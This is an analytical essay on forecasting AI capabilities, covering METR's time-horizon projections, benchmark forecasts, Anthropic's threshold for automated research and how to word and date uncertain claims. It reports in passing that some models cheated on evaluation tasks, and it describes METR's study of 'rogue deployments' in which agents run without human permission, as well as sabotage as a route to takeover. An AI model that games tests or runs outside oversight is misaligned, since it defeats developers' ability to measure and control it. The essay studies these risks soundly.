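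The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its task suite and had corrected a modelling mistake that inflated recent models' horizons (METR, 2026). The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, and reversing a 20% reduction would raise GPT-5.4's figure only to about 7.1 hours. The grading rule matters more, because Smith reports that GPT-5.4 cheated on some tasks, and counting those attempts as successes gives about 13 hours, just under the limit.

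These figures leave out GPT-5.5, which METR's chart does not cover, and any model that only OpenAI's staff were using. The nearest evidence is the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026). OpenAI may have had an equally capable version in late April, 60 days before METR published that result. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours under the standard grading, which is below the projected limit, but 71 hours when its cheating attempts are excluded, which is far above it. The projection therefore held for the public model METR had measured, but it is unclear whether it held for OpenAI's internal models.

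Other developers' models came closer to the limit or passed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was just below it at about 12 hours, though with a very wide interval. On 8 May, METR added both an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and its warning about measurements above 16 hours. This suggests that the model scored in the unreliable range, above METR's limit for OpenAI. METR had derived its projection from the growth of OpenAI's models and applied it only to OpenAI, so such a score doesn't refute it. But a reader who took METR's finding to mean that no AI would have a horizon above 13 hours in the spring of 2026 was probably misled.

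METR's projection also did not cover misuse, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, or whether the model was likely to pursue goals of its own. It left out most ways a model could sabotage its developer's work, though METR acknowledged that such sabotage could contribute to a takeover without either of the two dangers.

One successful outcome is weak evidence that the method is sound. A careless method whose 97.5% limits hold only 80% of the time would probably also have passed this test. METR would need dozens of such projections to distinguish a careless method from a sound one. The central trend gives a slightly more informative check, since 5.7 hours could have been too far above or below it.

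METR has since replaced part of the projection with a measurement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access lets METR measure how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones at the time of testing, but METR still has to project how capable models will be in the months that follow.

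### Forecasting benchmark scores

Another method is to predict scores on particular benchmarks. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026. It made separate predictions for low and high elicitation, which show how much a prediction depends on the effort people put into getting better performance from the models.

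They compared six methods and chose one with two steps. The first predicts a general measure of quality from a model's release date. They used its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings of the best models had risen roughly in a straight line over time. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score:

rating = *c* × date + *d*, and score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*), where σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for time horizons.

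The data determine the constants *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*. The curve has more data than the straight line because it can use all models, not only those that were the best of their time.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on data from 38 models by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. For the best models of each period, the chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Another two-step method had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points but needed data that were harder to obtain. Some of these predictions were only two months ahead, so they are a poor guide to accuracy over a year.

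For the low-elicitation predictions, the researchers ran 17 models on software and hacking tasks, using a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation predictions, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they used METR's results and made only one prediction.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Expected date of strong performance (95% interval) |
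|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | none | 1.0, the level of human experts, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume high elicitation. With low elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified only in January 2028, almost two years later. Someone told only that "AI will reach 90%" could therefore be wrong about the date by that much, even if the estimated trend is correct.

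The high-elicitation prediction for SWE-Bench Verified was roughly right. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, which was among the best public results at the turn of the year. That is about six points below the prediction and within the method's typical error. The score doesn't test the low-elicitation prediction of 54%, because Anthropic used its own setup. Testing that prediction properly would require running the newer models with the original simple scaffold and its limits.

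The same problem is more serious for the RE-Bench prediction. METR's and Anthropic's scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of that benchmark differ by 0.30, which is more than the 0.27 between the predicted score of 0.73 and the human level of 1.0, so whether the prediction came true may depend on who ran the test. Cybench scores also depend on the scaffold and the number of attempts.

The results that Pimpale and colleagues call forecasts are closer to projections. They based almost all of them on AI models that had improved mainly through larger initial training. They warned that newer "reasoning" models, which developers train to use more computing time per answer, might improve faster, but they did not estimate the probability of this or adjust their predictions for it.

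### Choosing which trend to extend

A common objection to such projections is that they depend on which years the analyst includes. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and about four months for the most recent models. ryan_greenblatt (2025) found a similar spread between periods in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The last two columns of the table below show how much a time horizon would grow at each rate.

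| Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 times | 15 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 2.6 times | 42 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 110 days | 3.2 times | 100 times |

For a six-month projection, the choice of period changes the result by less than a factor of two. That is smaller than the uncertainty in the starting estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the top of the interval was almost five times the bottom. Over two years, the fastest rate gives nine times as much growth as the slowest, so the choice of period largely determines the result. METR projected only six months ahead, which answers most of this objection, but the objection still applies to anyone who extends the chart to 2030.

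Measuring growth over a long period includes more models and averages out chance, while a short period better reflects current methods. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same rate. METR's November 2026 figure still corresponds to growth of about ten times a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

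The projection also depends on the choice of curve. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it doesn't show that there is none.

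ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis left the doubling time almost unchanged, notes that METR may have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks. Outsiders cannot test whether it did. If it did, a typical professional would need longer for those tasks than METR's figures suggest. The measured horizons of recent models, which depend most on hard tasks, would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

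### Breaks in the trend

Trends in AI capability have changed before. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had clearly accelerated, which seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress in other skills may not have accelerated as much.

One reply is that a break has to be very large to matter within a few months. OpenAI's measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Even with the 60-day shift, it would have had to double every 70 days to reach 20 hours by 10 April 2026, nearly twice as fast as the four-month trend. The acceleration of 2024 would not have been enough by itself, though a smaller one would have sufficed if the true starting level was near the top of METR's interval. An analyst can do this calculation for any projection,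 and readers can judge a required doubling time more easily than a vague warning about breakthroughs.

A projection that assumes "the trend holds" can become circular. If models exceed the projected limit, the analyst can say that the trend broke and the projection wasn't wrong. METR came close to this in its earlier assessment of GPT-5, which covered "incremental development" and defined it partly as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. That definition itself limits how capable the later models covered by the assessment can be. METR acknowledges the problem and says it will instead define such assessments by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power.

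Inputs are useful for projection because a developer knows many of them in advance. If OpenAI plans to use ten times as much computing power in its next training run, it can tell METR beforehand, and METR can reject the assumption of no large increase. Algorithmic breakthroughs are harder to account for in advance, since even the company may not recognise one until it has trained a model. METR hoped to work with developers to judge how likely breaks from the trend are and to detect them early.

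### Beyond the longest tasks

Analysts can check a projection only if the test can measure the projected level. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tested the limits of its suite with a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. To reach the projected 13 hours 25 minutes on the full suite, a model would therefore have had to outperform the composite. METR did not consider its suite saturated for the model it was testing, and it was probably right, but a suite that is adequate for today's model can still be unable to check the projection made from it.

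METR's November 2026 update extends the range with longer tasks. Cotra also questions whether hours remain a suitable unit. A month-long software project is easier to divide among several people than a one-hour job such as finding the cause of a failed test, where each step depends on the last. If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, a group of AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any length.

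If long projects can be divided into short tasks, a projection in hours could badly understate what models will do, because growth from 80 hours to 1,000 might need no new ability. Cotra thinks this division would probably not work completely, because dividing a six-month project so well that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But it might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, since AI agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people do. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need, which would count a project that the team can split up as easier than one it can't.

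### From benchmark scores to harm

The weakest step in METR's argument may be the last, from performance on software tasks to danger in the world. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its group of human testers is small and unrepresentative. One of the original METR paper's main authors shares some of these concerns. In a post for METR (2026), this author defends the core results but thinks many people overstate the results' precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

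Unrealistic tasks make METR's conclusion safer in one respect. If benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work, real performance should fall below any upper limit on benchmark performance, and METR relied on this. The argument fails if a model is better at something dangerous than its software score suggests, or if the gap between benchmarks and real work closes. In November 2026, the gap was still visible in tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America explains that developers can easily apply reinforcement learning to coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but not to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

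METR's judgement that a 20-hour horizon was too short for a tenfold speed-up in research is now partly testable. By late 2026, the best public models could do tasks about a working week long, and Cotra roughly estimated that AI had sped up research labour at Anthropic about tenfold. Both figures are uncertain, and the second is for a different company. They fit METR's view that 20 hours was not enough, but they also suggest that AI may have reached METR's danger level about five months after its six-month projection ended.

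## When a safety threshold counts as met

A developer may treat a capability threshold as met because it has observed the capability in a model, because it cannot rule the capability out, or because it expects the capability to arrive. All three reasons can lead to the same safeguards, but each supports a different claim about what AI can do today. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated that its newest model did not meet one of its thresholds. The next day, it stated that the company had met that same threshold because of what it expected from future models.

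### Three grounds for the same decision

| Ground | What the developer claims | What would show the claim to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | An existing model has the capability. | A fault in the test |
| Not ruled out | The evidence is too weak to show that an existing model lacks it. | Evidence, already available, that the model lacks it |
| Expected | The capability will probably arrive within a stated period. | The end of the period, if the capability has not arrived |

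Observing the capability directly is the simplest ground for counting a threshold as met. If the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, a model meets it by doing so in a realistic test, which other testers can repeat. Developers seldom get such direct evidence of the most dangerous capabilities, and they want safeguards in place before a model first succeeds.

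The second ground reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed a model to keep the company's lower safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4. In the weapon-planning trial, for instance, the benefit to participants was not far below Anthropic's limit. Anthropic released the model that month with its stronger safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

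Such a precaution can be right even if the model probably lacks the capability. Let *p* be the probability that the model has it, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *c* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the developer should add them at any probability above 5%. Even if the developer rightly does so at 10%, a newspaper would be wrong to report that the model had dangerous abilities.

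A developer's tests may also be saturated, leaving it unable to rule a capability out. A developer that relies on the third ground instead is forecasting, and may be quite sure that its present models lack the capability.

### A threshold for the pace of research

The threshold that Anthropic declared met concerns AI that automates research and development. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, there are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

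1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve.
2. The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
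4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double its rate if compute growth doesn't speed up. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together is equivalent to nine times as much computing power. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' worth of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which used to take three years.

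The July version is stricter than the April one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. The last condition was also weaker in April, because greater acceleration only had to be possible. Suppose that capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, that without AI the rate would now have fallen to 5, and that AI keeps it at 10. This counts as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than it was before. Anthropic explains that in such a case AI might only keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The change fits that purpose, but it also made the threshold harder to meet, and it took effect one week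 before the date covered by the August risk report.

Anthropic does not specify in the policy whether "expect" refers to the present or the future. Benchmark results come late, so Anthropic might expect pending results to show that progress has already doubled, which would be a nowcast. Or it might expect its later models to cause a doubling that has not begun, which would be a forecast. Anthropic also does not specify how likely the doubling has to be or how soon it has to come. Without a time limit, a company that expects AI to double the pace of research at some point in the next 20 years already meets the condition.

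### August to November 2026

| Date | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Not met; acceleration from AI is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Share-offering filing | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | This has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
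| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly met by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Met, because of what Anthropic expects |

SiliconANGLE reports that when Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in August, it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, which is likely one reason for the lower confidence.

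The private version of the report, with its central estimate just below 2, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR, whose calculation from the private figures gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was confident of being below the threshold.

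In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, even though it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. "Plausible" therefore means here that METR could not dismiss the possibility, not that most of its researchers thought it likely. This is the second of the three grounds, applied to a past date.

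On 6 November, Cotra went further, concluding from METR's public assessment of Anthropic's pace in October that the threshold "has already been crossed". The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July, so they and Cotra don't contradict each other. Cotra's conclusion depends on METR's central estimate of a doubling, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3.

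People who agree on every measurement can also disagree about whether the threshold has been met if they use different baselines. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the 2025 speed-up came from causes other than AI, though it believed AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Suppose the old pace was 1, other causes raised it to 1.5, and AI then raised it to 2. Progress has doubled compared with the old pace. But if the middle period lasted three generations of models, the baseline under the July wording is 1.5, and progress is only 1.33 times as fast.

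### Three versions of one paragraph

Anthropic made its next statements in documents for investors. A US company must file a registration statement, which includes a section on the risks of the business, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

Zinner compares the three versions of the paragraph on accelerating research. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In the second, Anthropic added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on that amendment, explains that Anthropic based this assessment on internal estimates and its expectations for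 the next generation of models. Anthropic also wrote that it was considering a policy change that would guarantee human control over the development of its most advanced models.

In the third version, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model. It was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

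The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, the day before. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers.

### How both statements can be true

The system card covers one model, while the filing covers the company's rate of progress across models, including unfinished ones. Suppose a company releases three models at six-month intervals, which score 100, 105 and 110 on some index, and expects the next to score 120 after another six months. When the third model comes out, progress has been steady at 5 points per half-year. The company can correctly report that this model is no sign of a doubling in the rate of progress, and also that it expects the rate to double with the next model.

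The difference between a model and a trend matters in practice because Anthropic ties some of its commitments to the threshold and others to particular models. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research and what the company calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. The policy also calls for systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and for internal testers who are better at finding ways around the safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined.

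A stricter rule applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and omits important information, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. Read literally, this rule doesn't apply when the threshold counts as met only because a model is expected to cross it, since no existing model has done so. Anthropic's promise to delay development is worded more broadly. It applies when Anthropic has developed such a model or "will imminently develop" one, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A second promise of delay depends on competitors having strong safety measures. The declaration of 10 November may therefore require Anthropic to build safeguards without requiring it to obtain a review or slow down.

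### The case for acting on expectation

The argument for letting a forecast trigger safeguards has five premises:

1. Evidence of an acceleration arrives after the acceleration has begun.
2. The safeguards take a long time to build.
3. Models become more capable in the meantime.
4. The developer's forecast is reliable enough to act on.
5. Acting too early costs less than acting too late.

If the first three claims are true, a developer that waits for an observation before building safeguards will have them late, by the delay in the evidence plus the time needed to build them. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence arrives three months late and the safeguards take six months to build. The developer would then spend nine months without adequate protection. If the pace of progress had doubled, those nine months would bring as much progress as eighteen months did before.

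The events of 2026 support the first premise well. Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an acceleration only after the fact and described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". METR published its judgement about 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later, even though it had far better access than most outsiders. The delay may also grow, because Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

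In its spring review of the February risk report, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators. The 1.97 figure came from one of the leading indicators in the private August report, so they were evidently informative. They also shorten the delay, which slightly weakens the case for relying on forecasts, because a company that can estimate its current pace well has less need to predict next year's.

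Good evidence also supports the third premise, at least on tasks with checkable answers. At the pace METR found in November, the length of task the best public models can manage would have roughly doubled between 15 July and when METR published its review.

The second premise is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. Nobody could build unprecedented security or log every important step of AI development in a week, but Anthropic doesn't state in its policy how long these measures would take to build. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned in the November filing that its models might improve faster than it could develop, test and introduce safeguards for them. That warning doesn't establish how long any safeguard takes. The premise is also false for some safeguards. A developer can cancel a release or restrict access to a model within a day, so it can wait for better evidence before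 taking those measures.

The fourth premise has the least support, because outsiders have not seen the forecasts. Past errors indirectly give it some support. Anthropic noticed an acceleration too late, and Cotra's January forecast of time horizons already looked much too low by March. If people who follow the field closely tend to underestimate its pace, waiting for certainty is riskier than it seems. But past underestimates don't show that any particular forecast of a doubling is correct.

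Whether the fifth premise is true depends on the safeguard. Better logs and stronger security are useful even if the doubling never comes, so a fairly low probability is enough to justify them. A pause in development costs far more, and it may do little good if competitors carry on, which is Anthropic's stated reason for not promising one unconditionally. Each safeguard therefore has its own break-even probability, *c*/*L* in the earlier formula. A threshold that is either met or not met is a crude way to manage safeguards whose costs differ so much. A forecast of 30% could justify better logs now but not yet a pause.

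The evidence supports starting early on inexpensive safeguards that take a long time to put in place, even without much confidence in the forecast. It does not support treating a declaration based on expected capabilities as a measurement of what AI can do now.

### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. In its wider assessment of the company, METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not communicate because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner sees this as an important difference from the earlier disagreement, which was about acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data and that an outside evaluator could at least examine. A declaration based on expectation rests on forecasts that the public can't see.

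A trusted reviewer can examine the forecasts in private, as METR's work at Anthropic shows, and METR was willing to publish a less reassuring conclusion than the company's. But METR's review concerned the situation in July and came out five days before the declaration, so it can't count as an endorsement of what Anthropic decided afterwards. According to The Next Web, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by the time of the August report.

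A second reply is that secrecy is at least as harmful when a company finds that a threshold has *not* been met. If Anthropic wrongly declares the threshold met, it may build some safeguards sooner than necessary, but if it wrongly declares the threshold not met, safeguards may be missing when people need them. For example, only readers of the private version of the August report learned how close Anthropic might be to a doubling. The demand for checkable evidence should therefore apply to both findings, and more strongly to the reassuring finding that the threshold has not been met.

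METR reported that Anthropic made its redactions to avoid helping competitors. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, defended them on this ground but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping competitors is a serious reason to hide training methods, but a much weaker reason to hide a probability and a date. If Anthropic announced that it saw a 70% chance of a doubling by the following June, competitors would learn little about how to achieve one, and in June everyone could compare the forecast with the results.

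### Choosing between "observed" and "expected"

A company can suit its message to its audience by telling investors what it expects and telling customers or regulators what it has not observed. IT之家 notes sceptics' argument that a prospectus is partly promotional, so a claim to be close to self-improving AI may be a sales pitch. But investors can sue a company that omits a known risk from its prospectus, so caution alone would also have been a reason to include the declaration.

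The policy's condition, "observe *or* expect", limits this freedom because Anthropic can't avoid meeting the threshold by pointing out that it has observed nothing yet. Anthropic applied the condition against itself, which is some evidence of good faith.

A company has more freedom in deciding when an expectation is strong enough. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that, given its expectations for the next generation, it might soon meet the threshold. If it already expected a doubling, the first condition was met that day. Otherwise, it changed its mind within eight days, perhaps because it received new results or accepted a lower probability as enough, and outsiders can't tell which. The same question arises for August. A company that puts its acceleration just below 2 and expects AI to keep speeding up its research would seem to expect a factor above 2. Anthropic could answer that the other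 conditions, particularly the one about the baseline, were not met, but there is too little public evidence to judge that answer.

A company can also change the threshold itself. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Under the April wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" certain well-supported groups. Since May, it has to be able to replace scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic's models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The revision made the threshold harder to meet in this respect, but it also lowered the scale of harm in question, from catastrophes far worse than COVID-19 to ones comparable with it. A reader who saw only "threshold not met" under both versions would not know that the threshold had changed.

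The most direct remedy is to attach the same duties to a threshold whether the company says a model has crossed it or expects one to. Anthropic now must get outside review only for models that have crossed the threshold. Under this change, a declaration based on expectation would also require review, so the reviewers could examine the forecasts while there is still time to act on them.

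## How to word and date each kind of claim

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" combines measurement and projection in one condition, so readers have to work out which one applies. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and central banks also report both what they know and what they expect, and each has developed its own way of marking the difference.

### Information, assumption and judgement

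US intelligence agencies tightened their rules after the well-known failure of their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate contained unexplained confidence statements, according to a research paper from National Intelligence University. In 2004, Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports express uncertainty properly, and a directive known as ICD 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has amended it since.

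Under ICD 203, analysts have to distinguish the information they collected from their assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgement is a conclusion they draw from the information, their analysis and their assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the judgement.

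METR's projection for OpenAI's models combined a measured time horizon, an assumption that no breakthrough would come, and a judgement about what length of horizon would be dangerous.

ICD 203 also separates likelihood, the probability of an event, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance, but with low confidence, because one piece of news could change the estimate. ICD 203 prohibits analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

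### Projections in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, distinguishes projections from predictions. Its projections depend on assumptions, for example about future emissions, that may turn out to be false. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC estimated that the world was about 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900. For the last two decades of this century, it projected warming of 1.0–1.8°C if emissions are very low and 3.3–5.7°C if they are very high. The IPCC gave no probabilities for these emissions paths, so neither range is a forecast, and a newspaper that reports 5.7°C without mentioning very high emissions wrongly presents it as one.

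The IPCC also separates likelihood from confidence. It assigns one of five confidence levels based on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree, and it normally adds a likelihood only if confidence is high. However, the IPCC and the US intelligence agencies define the same words differently.

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
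| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with an 85% probability is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. An AI company that writes "likely" without a number leaves readers to guess which scale it is using, if any.

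### Uncertainty about the past

The Bank of England's fan chart for economic growth shows why a claim about the present also needs a margin of error. The Bank drew shaded bands spreading out from its central estimate so that growth should fall inside the whole fan 90 times out of 100. The fan begins to the left of the line that marks the present because statisticians keep revising growth figures long after first publishing them. The bands to the left of the line show how far the Bank thought those revisions might go, and the bands to the right show uncertainty about the future.

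A chart of AI capability could use the same design. It would need a wide band at today's date, because outsiders have not tested the newest internal models and even the existing measurements have large margins of error. A single line up to today, with a band only afterwards, would suggest to readers that current capability is known precisely.

Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping fan charts, partly because they told the public little. He preferred that the Bank publish alternative scenarios to explain what might go differently and why.

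### How readers understand "likely"

Readers can misinterpret terms such as "very likely" even when a report defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. The answers were usually closer to 50% than the official definitions, even among people who had the definitions in front of them. They also varied with people's views on climate change. If a reader takes "very likely" to mean 70% when the writer means at least 90%, the reader's estimate of the chance that the event won't happen is at least three times the writer's.

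Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 25 samples of people from 24 countries, using 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*. Some participants could consult the IPCC's table, while others saw the numerical range beside the verbal term in each sentence. The second group's answers were closer to what the IPCC meant, and the pattern was similar across the samples.

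Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities*. One group saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, another could click to open a table of ranges, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth got no help. Only the brackets helped much. With them, 66% of interpretations matched the standard on average, compared with 32% for people without help. About a third of interpretations were therefore still wrong even when the range was printed next to the term.

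Plain numbers also preserve information that verbal bands lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to bands like those of ICD 203 and found that the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Those forecasts were about world politics, many with short deadlines, so the gain from using numbers may be smaller for questions about AI that nobody has much practice answering.

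### Dates in METR's and Anthropic's reports

The heading of METR's Frontier Risk Report includes the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR studied "rogue deployments", which are groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents inside AI companies "at the time of our assessment" could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. In a separate sentence, METR wrote that it expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to increase substantially "in the coming months".

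The two sentences are easy to tell apart. The first has a clear date, but the second has no end date or probability, and "plausibly" is not one of ICD 203's terms for likelihood. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which gave readers a rough idea of how long to rely on the finding.

A nowcast needs to give both the date it describes and the cutoff date for its evidence. Anthropic (2025) did this in a pilot report, before it had a rule for dating claims. The report described the state of risk as of early summer 2025, using evidence mostly up to 20 August. A claim about 1 June that uses evidence up to 20 August is better supported than one that uses evidence only up to May.

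Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a risk report had to cover every model that was public when the report came out. The current version replaced this requirement with the coverage date. The August report came out on the 14th, according to The Next Web, so Anthropic used the full 30 days the policy allows. Mowshowitz remarks that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. At the growth rate METR found in November, the best models can manage tasks about a fifth longer after 30 days. Nobody can write and check a report of nearly 200 pages in a day, though, so some delay is unavoidable and it is better to state it.

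Anthropic also has rules that work much like an expiry condition for its risk analyses. It must publish a new analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, so an outsider can't tell from the calendar when an old analysis has lapsed.

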